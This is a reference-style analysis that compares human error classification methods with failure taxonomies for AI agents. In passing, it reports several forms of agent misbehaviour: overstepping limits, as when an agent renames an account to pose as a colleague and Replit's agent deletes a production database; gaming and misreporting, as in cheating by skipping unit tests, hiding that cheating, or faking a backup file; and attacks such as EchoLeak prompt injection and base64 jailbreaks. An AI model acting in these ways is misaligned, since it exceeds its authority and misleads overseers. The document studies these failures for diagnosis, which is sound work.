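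When an agent investigates a bug or researches a question, it chooses each step based on what it has just found, so there may be no order of steps to write down in advance. Using the agent's own plan as the reference would hide many errors. If the agent in the Alex Turner run had written "rename the account" in its plan, the renaming would no longer count as an intrusion. Without a trustworthy plan, a reviewer can still compare the actions with the permissions, the required outcome and the conditions that must hold throughout. The reviewer can also see exact repetitions, but not whether they were errors, since checking twice whether a server has started is sensible.

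### The renamed account, step by step

The Alex Turner run has a reasonably clear reference plan: find Alex's account, send him the question, read the reply, clone the repository and start the server. Compared with that plan, the run contains these deviations:

| What happened | Comparison with the plan | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the user administration page | Not in the plan, unless it was looking for Alex there | Intrusion, or none |
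| It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" | Not in the plan | Intrusion, outside the authorised scope |
| It never found Alex's account | First planned step missing | Omission |
| It sent the question to another colleague | Planned action, wrong recipient | Wrong object |
| It reported in 81 turns that no answer had come | Planned step was to read the reply | Duration too long, or repetition |
| It never cloned the repository or started the server | Last two planned steps missing | Two omissions |

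A wrong object is a planned action done to the wrong target. The misdirected message is one, because the agent was supposed to send that question to somebody. The plan doesn't include renaming any account, so the renaming isn't a wrong object, even though the agent changed an account that it should have left alone.

The agent's waiting is safer to classify as "repetition" than as "too long", because the log contains 81 reports to the same effect. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 agent actions, so if the turns took about equally long, the agent waited for roughly 18 minutes. A colleague in a real office might easily take that long to answer. Classifying the wait as "too long" would require a time limit, which the plan doesn't give, or the knowledge that Alex had never received the question.

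The list has no entry for what those reports implied. A message that no answer has come yet suggests that the agent had asked Alex, but it had not. Wang and colleagues describe this as a false belief that he had been asked. The chat record shows who received the question, so a reviewer can record the false implication and leave the belief for later. The list also has no entry for the account name that the agent left behind. Failing to restore it violated a condition that should have held throughout, that the user directory stays as it was. This wasn't an omission from the plan, because the plan didn't include changing the name and so had no step for restoring it.

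### The 14 modes of MAST

Researchers who study AI agents have made their own lists of failures without starting from Hollnagel's. One of the best known is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It covers systems in which several agents work on a task together, for example by playing the programmer, reviewer and chief executive of a small software company. Six experts read 150 trajectories closely, spending more than 20 hours each, and drew the categories from what they found. Cemri and colleagues then applied the resulting 14 failure modes to 1,642 trajectories from seven systems.

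They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is complete agreement, after three rounds of five trajectories each. After each round they discussed their disagreements and rewrote, merged or removed modes, so the figure measures agreement among people who had worked out the definitions together. Kappa was 0.79 on trajectories from two systems that were not used to develop the list. An AI model labeled most of the 1,642 trajectories. It agreed with the human experts on 94% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. This implies that about 74% agreement would be expected by chance, presumably because most modes are absent from most runs.

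High agreement doesn't show that a mode is observable, however, since annotators can learn to infer the same cause from the same signs. The table sorts the modes by what a reader needs to apply Cemri and colleagues' definitions. A mode is observable if the log and the written task are enough, inferred if its definition names something about the agent that no log entry could confirm, and mixed if its definition combines the two. The percentages are shares of all the failures Cemri and colleagues recorded.

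| MAST mode | Share | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | 11.8% | Observable | Compare the result with the written requirements |
| Disobey role specification | 1.5% | Observable | Compare the actions with the written role |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | Observable | The step appears again after it was complete |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Mixed | The return to an earlier state is visible, but the truncated input behind it is a cause |
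| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Inferred | The log shows the agent continuing, not what it failed to recognise |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | Observable | The dialogue starts again |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Mixed | The missing question is visible, but the definition calls it an inability |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | Observable | The actions no longer serve the stated task |
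| Information withholding | 0.85% | Mixed | The message lacks the information, but the agent must also have had it |
| Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | Inferred | An agent may consider advice and reject it |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | Mixed | Text and action differ visibly, but the text may not be the reasoning behind the action |
| Premature termination | 6.2% | Observable | The run ends before the objectives are met |
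| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Observable | The check is missing or partial |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Observable | The check passes something that is wrong |

By this count, eight modes are observable, and they account for about 62% of the recorded failures. Four mixed modes account for about 24%, and two inferred modes for 14%. Some of these classifications are debatable. For instance, a reader needs to know the right answer from another source to recognise incorrect verification. The percentages also come mostly from runs with GPT-4o and other models of that period, so they are weak evidence about today's agents.

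Several of the observable modes are Hollnagel's under other names. Step repetition is a repetition, a missing verification is an omission, and task derailment is a series of intrusions. The mode "unaware of termination conditions" could be made observable by rewording it as "continued after the task was complete".

Cemri and colleagues' example of information withholding shows why the mixed modes cause trouble. A supervising agent tells a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address as the username. The second agent looks up the app's documentation, which specifies a phone number. It tries the email address anyway, gets an error, and asks the supervisor for the correct username and password without mentioning the phone number. Cemri and colleagues count this as withholding. But the second agent had just used the email address itself, so it may not have used the documentation,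 in which case it had nothing to withhold. The description "asked for new credentials without stating the required format" is true whether or not the agent withheld anything. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can result from withholding, ignored input or mismanaged context.

MAST's headings also imply causes. Step repetition comes under "system design issues", which Cemri and colleagues define as failures caused by design decisions or poor prompts. An annotator who records a repeated step therefore attributes it to design or prompts, although Wang and colleagues found, when they applied MAST's labels to their own sample, that the same failure mode can have many different causes.

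An observable failure mode may not fit every kind of agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams whose members each keep a private context. It reports that step repetition, lost history and conversation resets have no counterpart in these teams, because MAST's versions of these modes assume a shared process. For step repetition, this can only apply to the team's common conversation, since a single agent can still repeat itself, as the 81 reports of waiting show.

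### Lists that mix levels and a list built on evidence

Other lists mix forms and causes more freely. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a tool that uses a language model to find the step at which a run went wrong and classify the failure. It sorts failures into ten modes, grouped under reasoning, control flow and action. The control flow group includes "step loop", in which the agent repeats earlier steps without justification, and the reasoning group includes "context miss", in which the agent overlooks relevant information from its history.

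Suppose an agent overlooks the result of its own search and runs the search again five times. The labels "context miss" and "step loop" are both correct, because the first would explain the second. AgentScope collects candidates like these and then selects one as the decisive error, the failure whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. The step loop describes what the agent did, while the context miss is a proposed explanation, but AgentScope presents whichever it selects in the same format, as the root cause.

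To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues injected failures into successful runs, spread roughly evenly over the ten modes. This gave them 303 failed runs for which they knew the correct label. AgentScope named the right mode in 42% to 46% of them, compared with 18% to 21% for a language model that read the whole run at once. But an injected loop has no earlier cause in the agent, so the test can't show whether AgentScope would find the cause of a loop that an agent produced by itself.

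*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) mixes the levels even more widely in labelling 841 errors across 148 trajectories. Its categories include hallucination and misread tool output, which concern the model's processing, and repeated tool calls, which are visible in the log. They also include server responses such as "too many requests" and "not found". These are the easiest to observe because the server returns a numeric code, but they describe the environment's behaviour rather than the agent's.

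The label an error gets can depend on the list used. In one example from Deshpande and colleagues, an agent writes that it will call a search agent with a detailed task, but the code it generates prints the text of the task instead. They label this a tool selection error, but it would be a reasoning-action mismatch in MAST and a wrong action in CREAM. From the description "announced a call to the search agent, printed the task", a reader could apply any of the three labels.

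Wang, Zhu and colleagues developed a taxonomy of 12 modes of failure between agents and people from 695 incidents with deployed AI systems, which they collected from two public databases. They based each mode on observable evidence in the reports, not on inferred intentions or mental states. Two coders independently classified 139 of the incidents, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes.

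The 12 modes differ from MAST most in scope. One of them, "boundary violation", covers agents that reach further or do more than the user asked, and it appears in 261 of the 695 incidents. MAST has no such mode, and its nearest equivalents concern disobeying the task or the role. MAST may lack one because Cemri and colleagues drew mainly on programming exercises, mathematics problems and general questions, where there is little for an agent to damage. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 runs from similar collections, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system.

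Wang, Zhu and colleagues avoid guessing at the agent's mental states when defining the 12 modes, but their definitions often refer to the user's. A boundary violation, for example, goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and in another mode users do not know that they are dealing with an AI. Users' mental states are easier to establish than an agent's because people can testify to them, but a log of tool calls would not contain them. The coders also worked from press reports and database entries, so "observable" here means that somebody noticed the event and described it.

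Some of their kappas are above the 0.79 that annotators reached with MAST on unfamiliar systems, and others are below it. The two studies also coded very different material, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether annotators agree more easily on observable modes.

The 12 modes also describe something other than the form of an action. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use this to illustrate "insufficient control", because the founder had set a constraint but could not enforce it. In CREAM's terms, the deletion was an intrusion, and it was also outside the agent's authorised scope. A reviewer could record all three descriptions without contradiction and without knowing why the agent ran the command.

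## Which human causes fail for AI agents and what replaces them

Suppose the finance team archiving its old invoices gives one batch to a database technician and another to an AI agent, with the same five-step plan as before. Both skip the first step, backing up the live database, and do everything else correctly. A reviewer who compares the two records with the plan writes "no backup before the deletion" for both.

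The reasons could be quite different:

| The technician skipped the backup because | The agent skipped the backup because |
|---|---|
| the phone rang just after they had read the plan | an alert from another system entered its history just after the plan |
| they were eleven hours into a shift | the run was long, and the harness had shortened the history and lost the first step |
| they wanted to go home, and nobody checks backups | in training, runs that skipped slow steps had often earned a higher reward |
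| a forged email from the administrator said that backups were suspended | hidden text in one of the invoices said the same |
| the status page wrongly reported that a backup had already run | the status tool returned the same false report |

Both errors in the last row have the same cause, so repairing the status page removes both. The causes in the fourth row nearly match, since both workers were deceived. But the technician would probably not take orders from an invoice, whereas the agent's model receives the plan and the invoice as text in the same input. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when someone plants instructions in text that a model reads.

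The two errors in the second row need different remedies, although they too look alike because both come late in a long stretch of work. A night's sleep would help the technician but not the agent, which needs the plan stored somewhere the harness won't shorten it. Such shortening is a realistic risk. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who test agents on long professional tasks, describe a component that compacts the history as a shared feature of mainstream harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex.

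These rows suggest a way to classify any human cause. It has a *functional counterpart* if something about the agent contributes to the error in much the same way, so that a similar remedy would work. It *only looks alike* if the agent's errors appear in similar circumstances but need a different remedy. It *vanishes* if nothing about the agent corresponds to it.

### Fatigue, time of day and experience

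*Human reliability assessment of intelligent coal mine hoist system* lists the personal factors behind hoist operators' errors as fatigue, stress, attitude, attention, knowledge, experience and memory. The bodily factors do not apply to an AI agent, because a model has no body to tire and its parameters normally stay fixed while it works. *Dynamic Human Error Assessment in Emergency Using Fuzzy Bayesian CREAM* attributes operators' growing likelihood of error during an emergency to fatigue. An agent may also do worse late in a long run, when its history has grown or the harness has cut it. A new run of the same model starts without that history, whereas a technician's fatigue carries over to the next job.

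In CREAM, analysts rate the time of day. According to *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation*, daytime has no significant effect, while evening and night reduce reliability. An agent has no body clock, but its errors can still cluster in the evening. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system whose evening digest failed two days in a row. The system had switched to a substitute model provider, and daytime jobs had used up that provider's free quota. An analyst who ticked "evening" would have recorded when the digest failed but missed the exhausted quota that caused it.

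Inexperience as a cause of error applies only partly to AI agents. A technician who loses a database because there was no backup will probably never skip a backup again, but an agent that lost a database yesterday starts today's run with the same parameters. It does better only if somebody has added the lesson to its instructions or stored notes.

CREAM's division of personal conditions into temporary and permanent ones still works for AI agents, but the conditions in each category are different. An agent's temporary condition is whatever its current input contains, and its permanent condition is what training put into the model. Unlike technicians, whose traits vary from one person to the next, all copies of a model share the same permanent condition, so a finding about it applies to all of them until the developer releases a new version.

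### Slips and mistakes

Most of the causes in GEMS fare better than the bodily ones:

| Cause in GEMS | For an agent | What could play its part |
|---|---|---|
| Interference between two tasks | Functional counterpart | Text from both tasks in one input |
| Omission after an interruption | Functional counterpart | A message or tool error that arrives in the middle of the task |
| Capture by a familiar routine | Functional counterpart | A more common sequence in the training data |
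| Loss of an intention halfway | Either a counterpart or only alike | An instruction that no longer affects the output, or one that the harness deleted |
| Perceptual confusion | Functional counterpart | Two files or accounts with similar names |
| Mistimed check | Functional counterpart | A summary that wrongly marks a step as done |
| Bad rule | Functional counterpart | A faulty line in the standing instructions |
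| Missing knowledge | Counterpart in part | A gap in the training data |

The evidence for these rows varies, and several rest only on plausibility. Wu describes a good example of interference, in which a monitoring program's alert was saved in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received the alert's follow-up task and told the user to give a program full access to the disk. The man in Reason's example who greeted his visitors with "Smith speaking" had mixed up two tasks in a similar way. Both cases call for keeping the tasks apart, and Wu's system now removes alerts from the history before the model receives it.

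Capture is harder to confirm in an AI agent. A model trained to predict likely text could plausibly fall back on a familiar sequence, as the Welsh bus driver did. Investigators could check the driver's habits in the company's rosters, but people outside the developer can rarely inspect the training data that shaped a model's habits.

When an agent skips a backup it was told to make, "forgetting" can mean two different things. If the harness deleted the instruction while shortening the history, the model's input no longer contained it, and the remedy is to change how the harness shortens the history. If the instruction was still in the input but the model generated a plan without it, the comparison with a human lapse is fairer. The full text of the model's input would show which of the two happened.

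### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for investigating events in which the use of an AI agent causes harm. They draw on methods from human factors research, including HFACS, the accident classification system whose coders agreed so poorly in Olsen's test. Their framework has three kinds of cause:

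| Kind of cause | Categories | How it could lead to a skipped backup |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data; learning methods; system prompt; scaffolding | Feedback in training favoured quick completion |
| Contextual factors | Task definition; tools; information | The plan was vague about which database to back up |
| Cognitive errors | Observation; understanding; decision-making; action execution | The model generated a plan that ignored the first step |

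*System factors* are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the *system prompt*, which is the developer's standing instruction to the model, and *scaffolding*, which is most of what this reference calls the harness. In May 2025, xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to direct a particular response on a political topic, and Grok then brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In GEMS terms, the change gave the model a bad rule.

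Other system factors are harder to trace. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with full access to the model and its training, the company could only hypothesize that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem.

*Contextual factors* are specific to a deployment. A customer service agent may give generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from looking up the customer's orders. Ezell and colleagues also list unclear instructions, limited time or tokens (the units of text that a model processes), excessive access to tools, tools that don't work as expected, and planted text. Several of these match CREAM's performance conditions. A token limit resembles a lack of available time, and conflicting instructions resemble too many simultaneous goals.

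*Cognitive errors* are breakdowns in the agent's own functioning. They lie closest to the incident, but arise because of the system and the context. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four types with a coding agent that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a website:

- **Observation:** the agent overlooks an existing part of the code and plans a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it doesn't take account of what a subscription involves, so it writes nothing to bill customers again each month.
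- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer one.
- **Action execution:** it leaves out the code for handling errors.

The categories are meant to suggest hypotheses and help investigators find patterns across incidents. Using them doesn't require assuming that agents have human-like cognition or that the four steps map perfectly onto what agents do.

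Some causes can also fit both the system and context categories. A reward function, for example, is part of how developers build a model, but it also encodes the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose whichever category best helps them find a correction. This advice is practical, but it means that two investigators who can change different things could properly classify the same cause differently.

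### The four functions compared with CREAM's

Ezell and colleagues take their four functions from a 2017 work by Xing and others, but the list is nearly identical to Hollnagel's in CREAM. The number of failure types under each function differs more:

| CREAM | Failure types | Ezell and colleagues | Failure types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3 | Observation | 4 |
| Interpretation | 3 | Understanding | 4 |
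| Planning | 2 | Decision-making | 6 |
| Execution | 5 | Action execution | 3 |

CREAM's longest list is under execution, while the longest list for agents is under decision-making. The agent list includes misreading what the user wants, prioritizing the wrong instruction and making a plan that depends on an unavailable tool. This shift makes sense because software carries out most of an agent's actions, while the goals often come from several people at once. But the length of each list also depends on how finely its author divided the categories, so it isn't a measure of how common the errors are.

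Ezell and colleagues describe cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, but only some of the errors they list are observable. "Failure to take action" is observable, but it is a form of error and does not explain why the agent skipped the backup. A failure to notice relevant information might explain the omission, but nobody can observe it directly.

It can be hard to tell which function failed, as with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and reported. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would then reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, which would be a failure of understanding, or may have identified them and complied anyway, which would be a failure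 of decision-making. Public information about the incident isn't enough to determine which it was.

CREAM also rests on a model of control that the new framework lacks. According to *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, Hollnagel distinguished scrambled, opportunistic, tactical and strategic control, and held that people become more reliable as their control increases. It isn't obvious what would replace these levels in an agent. An operator in a panic may look and sound panicked, but a model can generate an orderly plan even without the information to support it.

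### Defects in the software

The harness and its tools can also cause an erroneous action even when the model works normally. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) studied defects in 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. The study sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code changes and sorted them into 34 types. Two researchers reviewed the sample and settled disagreements by discussion.

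They recorded three things about each fault: its type (the defect), its symptom (what a developer noticed) and its root cause. The most common symptoms were data and validation errors (22.7%), errors that stopped a run (19.3%) and exceptions that no part of the program handled (12.8%). Five of the 12 root causes account for most of the faults:

| Root cause | Faults | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
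| Data schema mismatches | 101 | 28.0% | One component passes on data in a form that the next can't use |
| Dependency drift | 79 | 21.9% | An outside software library changes and breaks the agent's software |
| State management complexity | 51 | 14.1% | Components read or update the shared record of the run inconsistently |
| Model interface instability | 42 | 11.6% | A model provider changes the requests or responses that the software relies on |
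| Error propagation failures | 29 | 8.0% | An error message disappears or loses its detail on the way to the user |

The counts for all 12 causes add up to 361, and the percentages are shares of that total. None of the 12 involves anything like attention, memory or judgement, yet several could produce the skipped backup. In CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, a defect in delegation prevented "coworker" agents from running. If the agent in charge had delegated the backup to a coworker, the plan and the model's request would both have been right, but no backup would have happened.

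Some symptoms point strongly to a cause. Of 28 failures to install the software, 26 came from dependency drift. Strange behaviour by an agent, such as repeating steps or departing from its role, was less informative. Of 24 such cases, 12 came from problems in managing the run's state. Shah and colleagues present these links as patterns of co-occurrence, not as proof of causation. The same people assigned both the symptoms and the causes, which may have strengthened the links.

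Cognitive causes are absent partly because the sample came from closed reports and accepted code changes, and excluded reports that nobody could reproduce. A model's occasional bad plan may never lead to a code change and is difficult to reproduce. The sample also includes many problems that stop an agent before it acts, such as failed installations.

In a survey by Shah and colleagues, 145 practitioners rated the relevance of the fault types to their work at an average of 3.97 out of 5. One respondent objected that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong, and Shah and colleagues accept that their categories may need a clearer place for these. A backup skipped because of a poor plan would be such a failure, since every call in the log would be valid.

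### Silent failures in one running system

Wu's system is a personal assistant that runs on one Mac and uses models from eight providers. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting news and writing the evening digest. Wu analysed 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in which something went wrong while every automatic indicator showed the system as healthy.

The first draft classified the incidents by the job or file that had failed. Wu discarded it because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs. For example, one program assumed that a model would always write the lines of its answer in a fixed order. When the model left a line out, every later item moved up one place and the user received a message with the wrong title. Any job that reads a model's output this way has the same weakness, so a list of failed jobs doesn't help predict the next failure. A check that searches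 all the code for the weakness can prevent it everywhere.

The replacement has five classes:

| Class | Mechanism | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct code meets an operating system or app that behaves unexpectedly | 1 |
| B | The code assumes a file location or data format that turns out to be wrong | 4 |
| C | Part of the software hides an error or removes the information about its cause | 5 |
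| D | The system turns an error or misleading input into confident false text | 4 |
| E | Somebody omits an operational step, or a diagnostic tool fails and its output looks normal | 8 |

In one Class D case, a malformed character in text from the web caused a request to a model to fail, and a logging function wrote the error message into the stream that carried the job's data. The next model received a collection of error messages and an instruction to find themes in them. It produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent this to the user as a routine report. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate stream.

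Wu divides the causes of such incidents into a *trigger* (the malformed character), an *amplifier* (the logging function) and a *concealer*, which keeps people from noticing. New triggers will always appear, so Wu recommends repairing the other two. Similarly, DREAM traces a crash back to the hedge or the badly placed line, which will still be there for the next driver.

Class E includes a real case that resembles the skipped backup. For 60 days, backups to an external drive failed because macOS had denied the backup program permission. The investigators rejected six hypotheses before they found the cause. macOS had also blocked their diagnostic tools, so the tools returned empty results, which the investigators took as normal. A reviewer would have found backups missing, though nobody had skipped a step.

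In another incident, a new daily job never ran because a person had to remember to add it to the computer's schedule and didn't. Fatigue and forgetting can still cause errors in systems built around AI, because people deploy and configure the agents, even when an agent takes over a technician's task.

Wu's "mechanism" mainly means how an error escaped notice, not why it happened, although some classes cover both. If an agent skips a backup because its model generated a poor plan, and a faulty monitor reports a successful backup, class C explains why nobody knew but not why the plan was poor.

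The evidence comes from one system and one operator. Wu and the AI model Claude, which helped build the system and drafted the paper, classified the incidents without independent annotators. The frequencies therefore probably don't carry over to other systems. The argument against classifying by location is stronger, because it only requires that the same mechanism recur in different places.

### What human-like biases support

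If language models share some biases with people, human error research might describe them better than their different construction suggests. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond "Hallucinations"* that models do share such biases. They liken the way models generate probable continuations of text to fast, intuitive human judgement, and note that models learn from human writing that already contains people's biases. They say explicitly that the comparison is a metaphor and does not imply mental states. Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it is weak evidence that any particular human bias occurs in models.

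The most useful part of their case is some theoretical work by OpenAI researchers on why models guess. Many tests of models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, it earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer cost $c$ points instead, a guess would earn on average

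$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of one point, guessing would pay only if the answer was more likely right than wrong.

Scoring that rewards a guess over a blank gives students and AI models the same incentive. An agent that fills in a missing customer number instead of asking may be following a policy that such scoring rewarded. In that case, its error has the same cause as the student's as well as the same form, and examiners and developers could use the same remedy. Flattery is similar, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer agreeable ones to correct ones.

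AI agents and people don't necessarily err in the same situations. Ezell and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which some models complied with harmful requests written in base64, a scheme that encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, though they normally refused the same requests in plain English. They also cite tests in which models succeeded at tasks in English but failed at the same tasks in other languages. A bilingual pharmacist who knew the rule for adjusting an antibiotic dose wouldn't forget it because the patient's notes were in French. These models are old, but an investigator who looked only for human weaknesses would not think to test for this kind of failure.

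Similar errors in humans and AI agents are a reason to test whether the human cause has a counterpart in the agent. Each bias needs its own test. For example, evidence that a model guesses like a student doesn't show whether an interruption would make it skip a backup.

### When the agent breaks the rule

The technician who skips the backup to get home early commits what Reason calls a violation. There is evidence that agents can do something similar. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose *chain of thought*, the working text that a model generates before its answer, contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works.

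Another agent might skip the same tests because the harness had deleted the instruction to run them. The planned tests would be missing from both logs, and the reviewer would record an omission in each case. A deliberate shortcut and a mistake can take the same form in agents, as they can in people.

"Deliberate" needs a definition that doesn't depend on what a model experiences. A violation could be called deliberate if the rule was in the model's input, the agent could have followed it, and the agent broke it because doing so served some other goal, such as a higher score or an earlier finish. The first two conditions are usually easy to check. The third requires an inference about causes, as it would for a person.

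Text in which the agent plans the shortcut is good evidence for the third condition, but the absence of such text is poor evidence against it. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrived at an action. They also cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for writing about cheating, and some models then hid the behaviour. A technician who falsely claims to have forgotten a rule does so to avoid blame, whereas training shaped what these models wrote.

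The cause affects which remedies will last. Repeating the backup instruction just before the deletion would help an agent that had lost it, but might do little for one whose training had rewarded skipping slow steps. A harness that blocks deletion until a backup file exists would stop both agents at first, but the second might then create an empty file to pass the check, which the first has no reason to do.

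Prompt injection fits neither category well. An agent that obeys a command hidden in an invoice may carry it out correctly and break no rule. The nearest human case is a clerk who pays a forged bill. A reviewer who calls the agent's act a violation blames it for the attacker's plan.

### Discard, keep or relocate

Discarding the human categories entirely would leave some agent failures unexplained. Words such as "forgot", "misunderstood" and "ignored" do suggest that the investigator knows something about the model's workings, and MAST's category of information withholding shows how easily such words go beyond the evidence. The 12 causes in the study by Shah and colleagues involve no psychology and mostly identify something a programmer can repair, but they can't explain a bad plan from a working system. Without any distinctions between kinds of model behaviour, an investigator could only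 record that "the model generated a bad plan", which is as circular as "agent error".

Ezell and colleagues keep the functions but drop the claim about minds. Their categories help direct an investigation, because a failure in which information never reached the model needs a different remedy from one in which the information reached it but had no effect. However, the evidence often can't support their finer distinctions, as happened with EchoLeak. They also put the functions in a fixed order, although a model may generate its description of the situation, its choice and the tool call as one continuous piece of text.

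Wu takes the third position for fabrication, placing the cause in the surrounding system. On this view, the models behaved as trained and the fault lay in their input. Human factors research gives this some support. *Human reliability assessment of intelligent coal mine hoist system* reports that researchers now generally consider it biased to attribute human errors solely to the person, though this still leaves the person as one cause among several.

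Two of Wu's own cases don't fit the position well. In one, the call to the model had failed and an ordinary program produced the plausible but false output, so the incident isn't evidence that the model behaved as trained. In the other, the model received an accurate list of research papers, but its output falsely stated that the user's project had been released. Wu attributes this to missing labels on the sources. Labels may well have prevented the error, but a different model might have written an accurate digest from the same list. If replacing the model would change the outcome, the model is one of the causes, and whoever chooses it needs to know that.

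"It behaved as trained" is also too broad, because it was presumably true of the agent that planned to skip its unit tests. Training is a cause outside the run and inside the model, so a list of causes limited to the surrounding system omits it.

The best option is to keep a small number of functional categories, tie each one to something in the record, and look for causes in the model, the harness and the surroundings under every category. Reason's four points at which a step can drop out of a job provide a starting point:

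| Where the backup dropped out | Human descriptions it replaces | Possible causes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction wasn't in the model's input | Forgot, was never told | The harness shortened the history; nobody included the step |
| It was in the input, but the model's plan lacks it | Didn't notice, misunderstood, followed a habit | Competing or planted text; patterns from training |
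| The plan has it, but no backup call follows | Lost the intention, cut a corner | A shortcut that training rewarded; a defect in delegation |
| The agent made the call, but no backup exists | Failed to check | A tool that reported false success; a missing permission |

If a status tool wrongly reports that a backup exists, the error belongs in the second row when the agent checked the tool before planning, and in the third when it checked afterwards. The table also doesn't separate deliberate from accidental omissions. A rewarded shortcut can keep a step out of the plan, and the record then looks the same as it would if habit had shaped the plan.

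## From an observed failure to its cause

The form of an error, such as a skipped backup, narrows down the cause only if some causes produce that form more often than others do. To find out, researchers need runs with the form and the cause recorded separately. Wang and colleagues come closest, recording for each of their 95 failed runs both the MAST modes that describe the visible failure and the point where the error entered.

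### Where the errors entered

All but seven of these runs come from Who&When, a collection of 184 failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Wang and colleagues looked for the *origin* of each failure, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. In the 88 Who&When runs, the median origin came 18% of the way through, or at step 9 of a 50-step run. The median gap between the origin and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

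In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first affected what the agent was working from, such as its plan, its list of facts or its reading of a web page. Wang and colleagues also sorted the origins into seven kinds:

| Kind of origin | Meaning | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent chose wrongly although it had adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | The agent asserted something it had not observed, or used a placeholder | 25 | 26% |
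| Integration | The agent misread or dropped an observation | 10 | 11% |
| Coordination | A handoff between agents went wrong | 8 | 8% |
| Interface | A tool or its connection failed | 7 | 7% |
| Specification | The task description was defective | 4 | 4% |
| Environment | An outside system failed | 1 | 1% |

In most runs (68), a message or tool result contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Missing information therefore can't explain why the error persisted in those 60 runs. It may still explain how some errors began, because only 32 runs already contained the evidence at that point.

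### What a label adds to the base rate

Wang and colleagues classified every failure origin by the phase of work and the part of the system it affected first. They found that each of the ten MAST modes that applied to at least five runs had origins in 4 to 11 combinations of phase and part. They conclude that a mode label doesn't identify the phase in which a control would have to act.

The number of combinations is a crude measure, because a mode that applies to 49 runs will have more different origins than one that applies to 5. A better test is to compare how often a kind of origin occurs among the runs with a label and among all 95 runs:

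| MAST label | Runs | Kind of origin | Share with the label | Share of all runs | Runs expected if unrelated | Actual runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | 44 | Decision | 36% | 42% | 18.5 | 16 |
| Incorrect verification | 44 | Fabrication | 36% | 26% | 11.6 | 16 |
| Step repetition | 33 | Integration | 18% | 11% | 3.5 | 6 |
| Task derailment | 15 | Coordination | 40% | 8% | 1.3 | 6 |

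When a reviewer knows only that a run failed, the chance of a wrong decision is 42%. Learning that a check passed something wrong lowers that chance to 36%, which hardly changes what the reviewer should look for, and somewhat raises the chance of a fabrication. The label "task derailment" is much more informative, since it raises the chance of a coordination fault from 8% to 40%.

The strength of such evidence is the ratio

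$$\frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{this kind of origin})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{any other origin})}$$

where 1 means that the label makes no difference. "Task derailment" applied to 6 of the 8 runs with a coordination fault and 9 of the other 87, a ratio of about 7. "Incorrect verification" applied to 16 of the 40 runs that began with a wrong decision and 28 of the other 55, a ratio of about 0.8.

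The strong result depends heavily on one system, though. CaptainAgent uses a manager to assemble a new team for each task, and in 10 runs the manager gave its team a garbled task or the wrong one. Nine of the 15 derailments began with those faulty handoffs. In a system with reliable handoffs, derailment would presumably have other causes, so a reviewer can't assume the 40% from this sample applies there.

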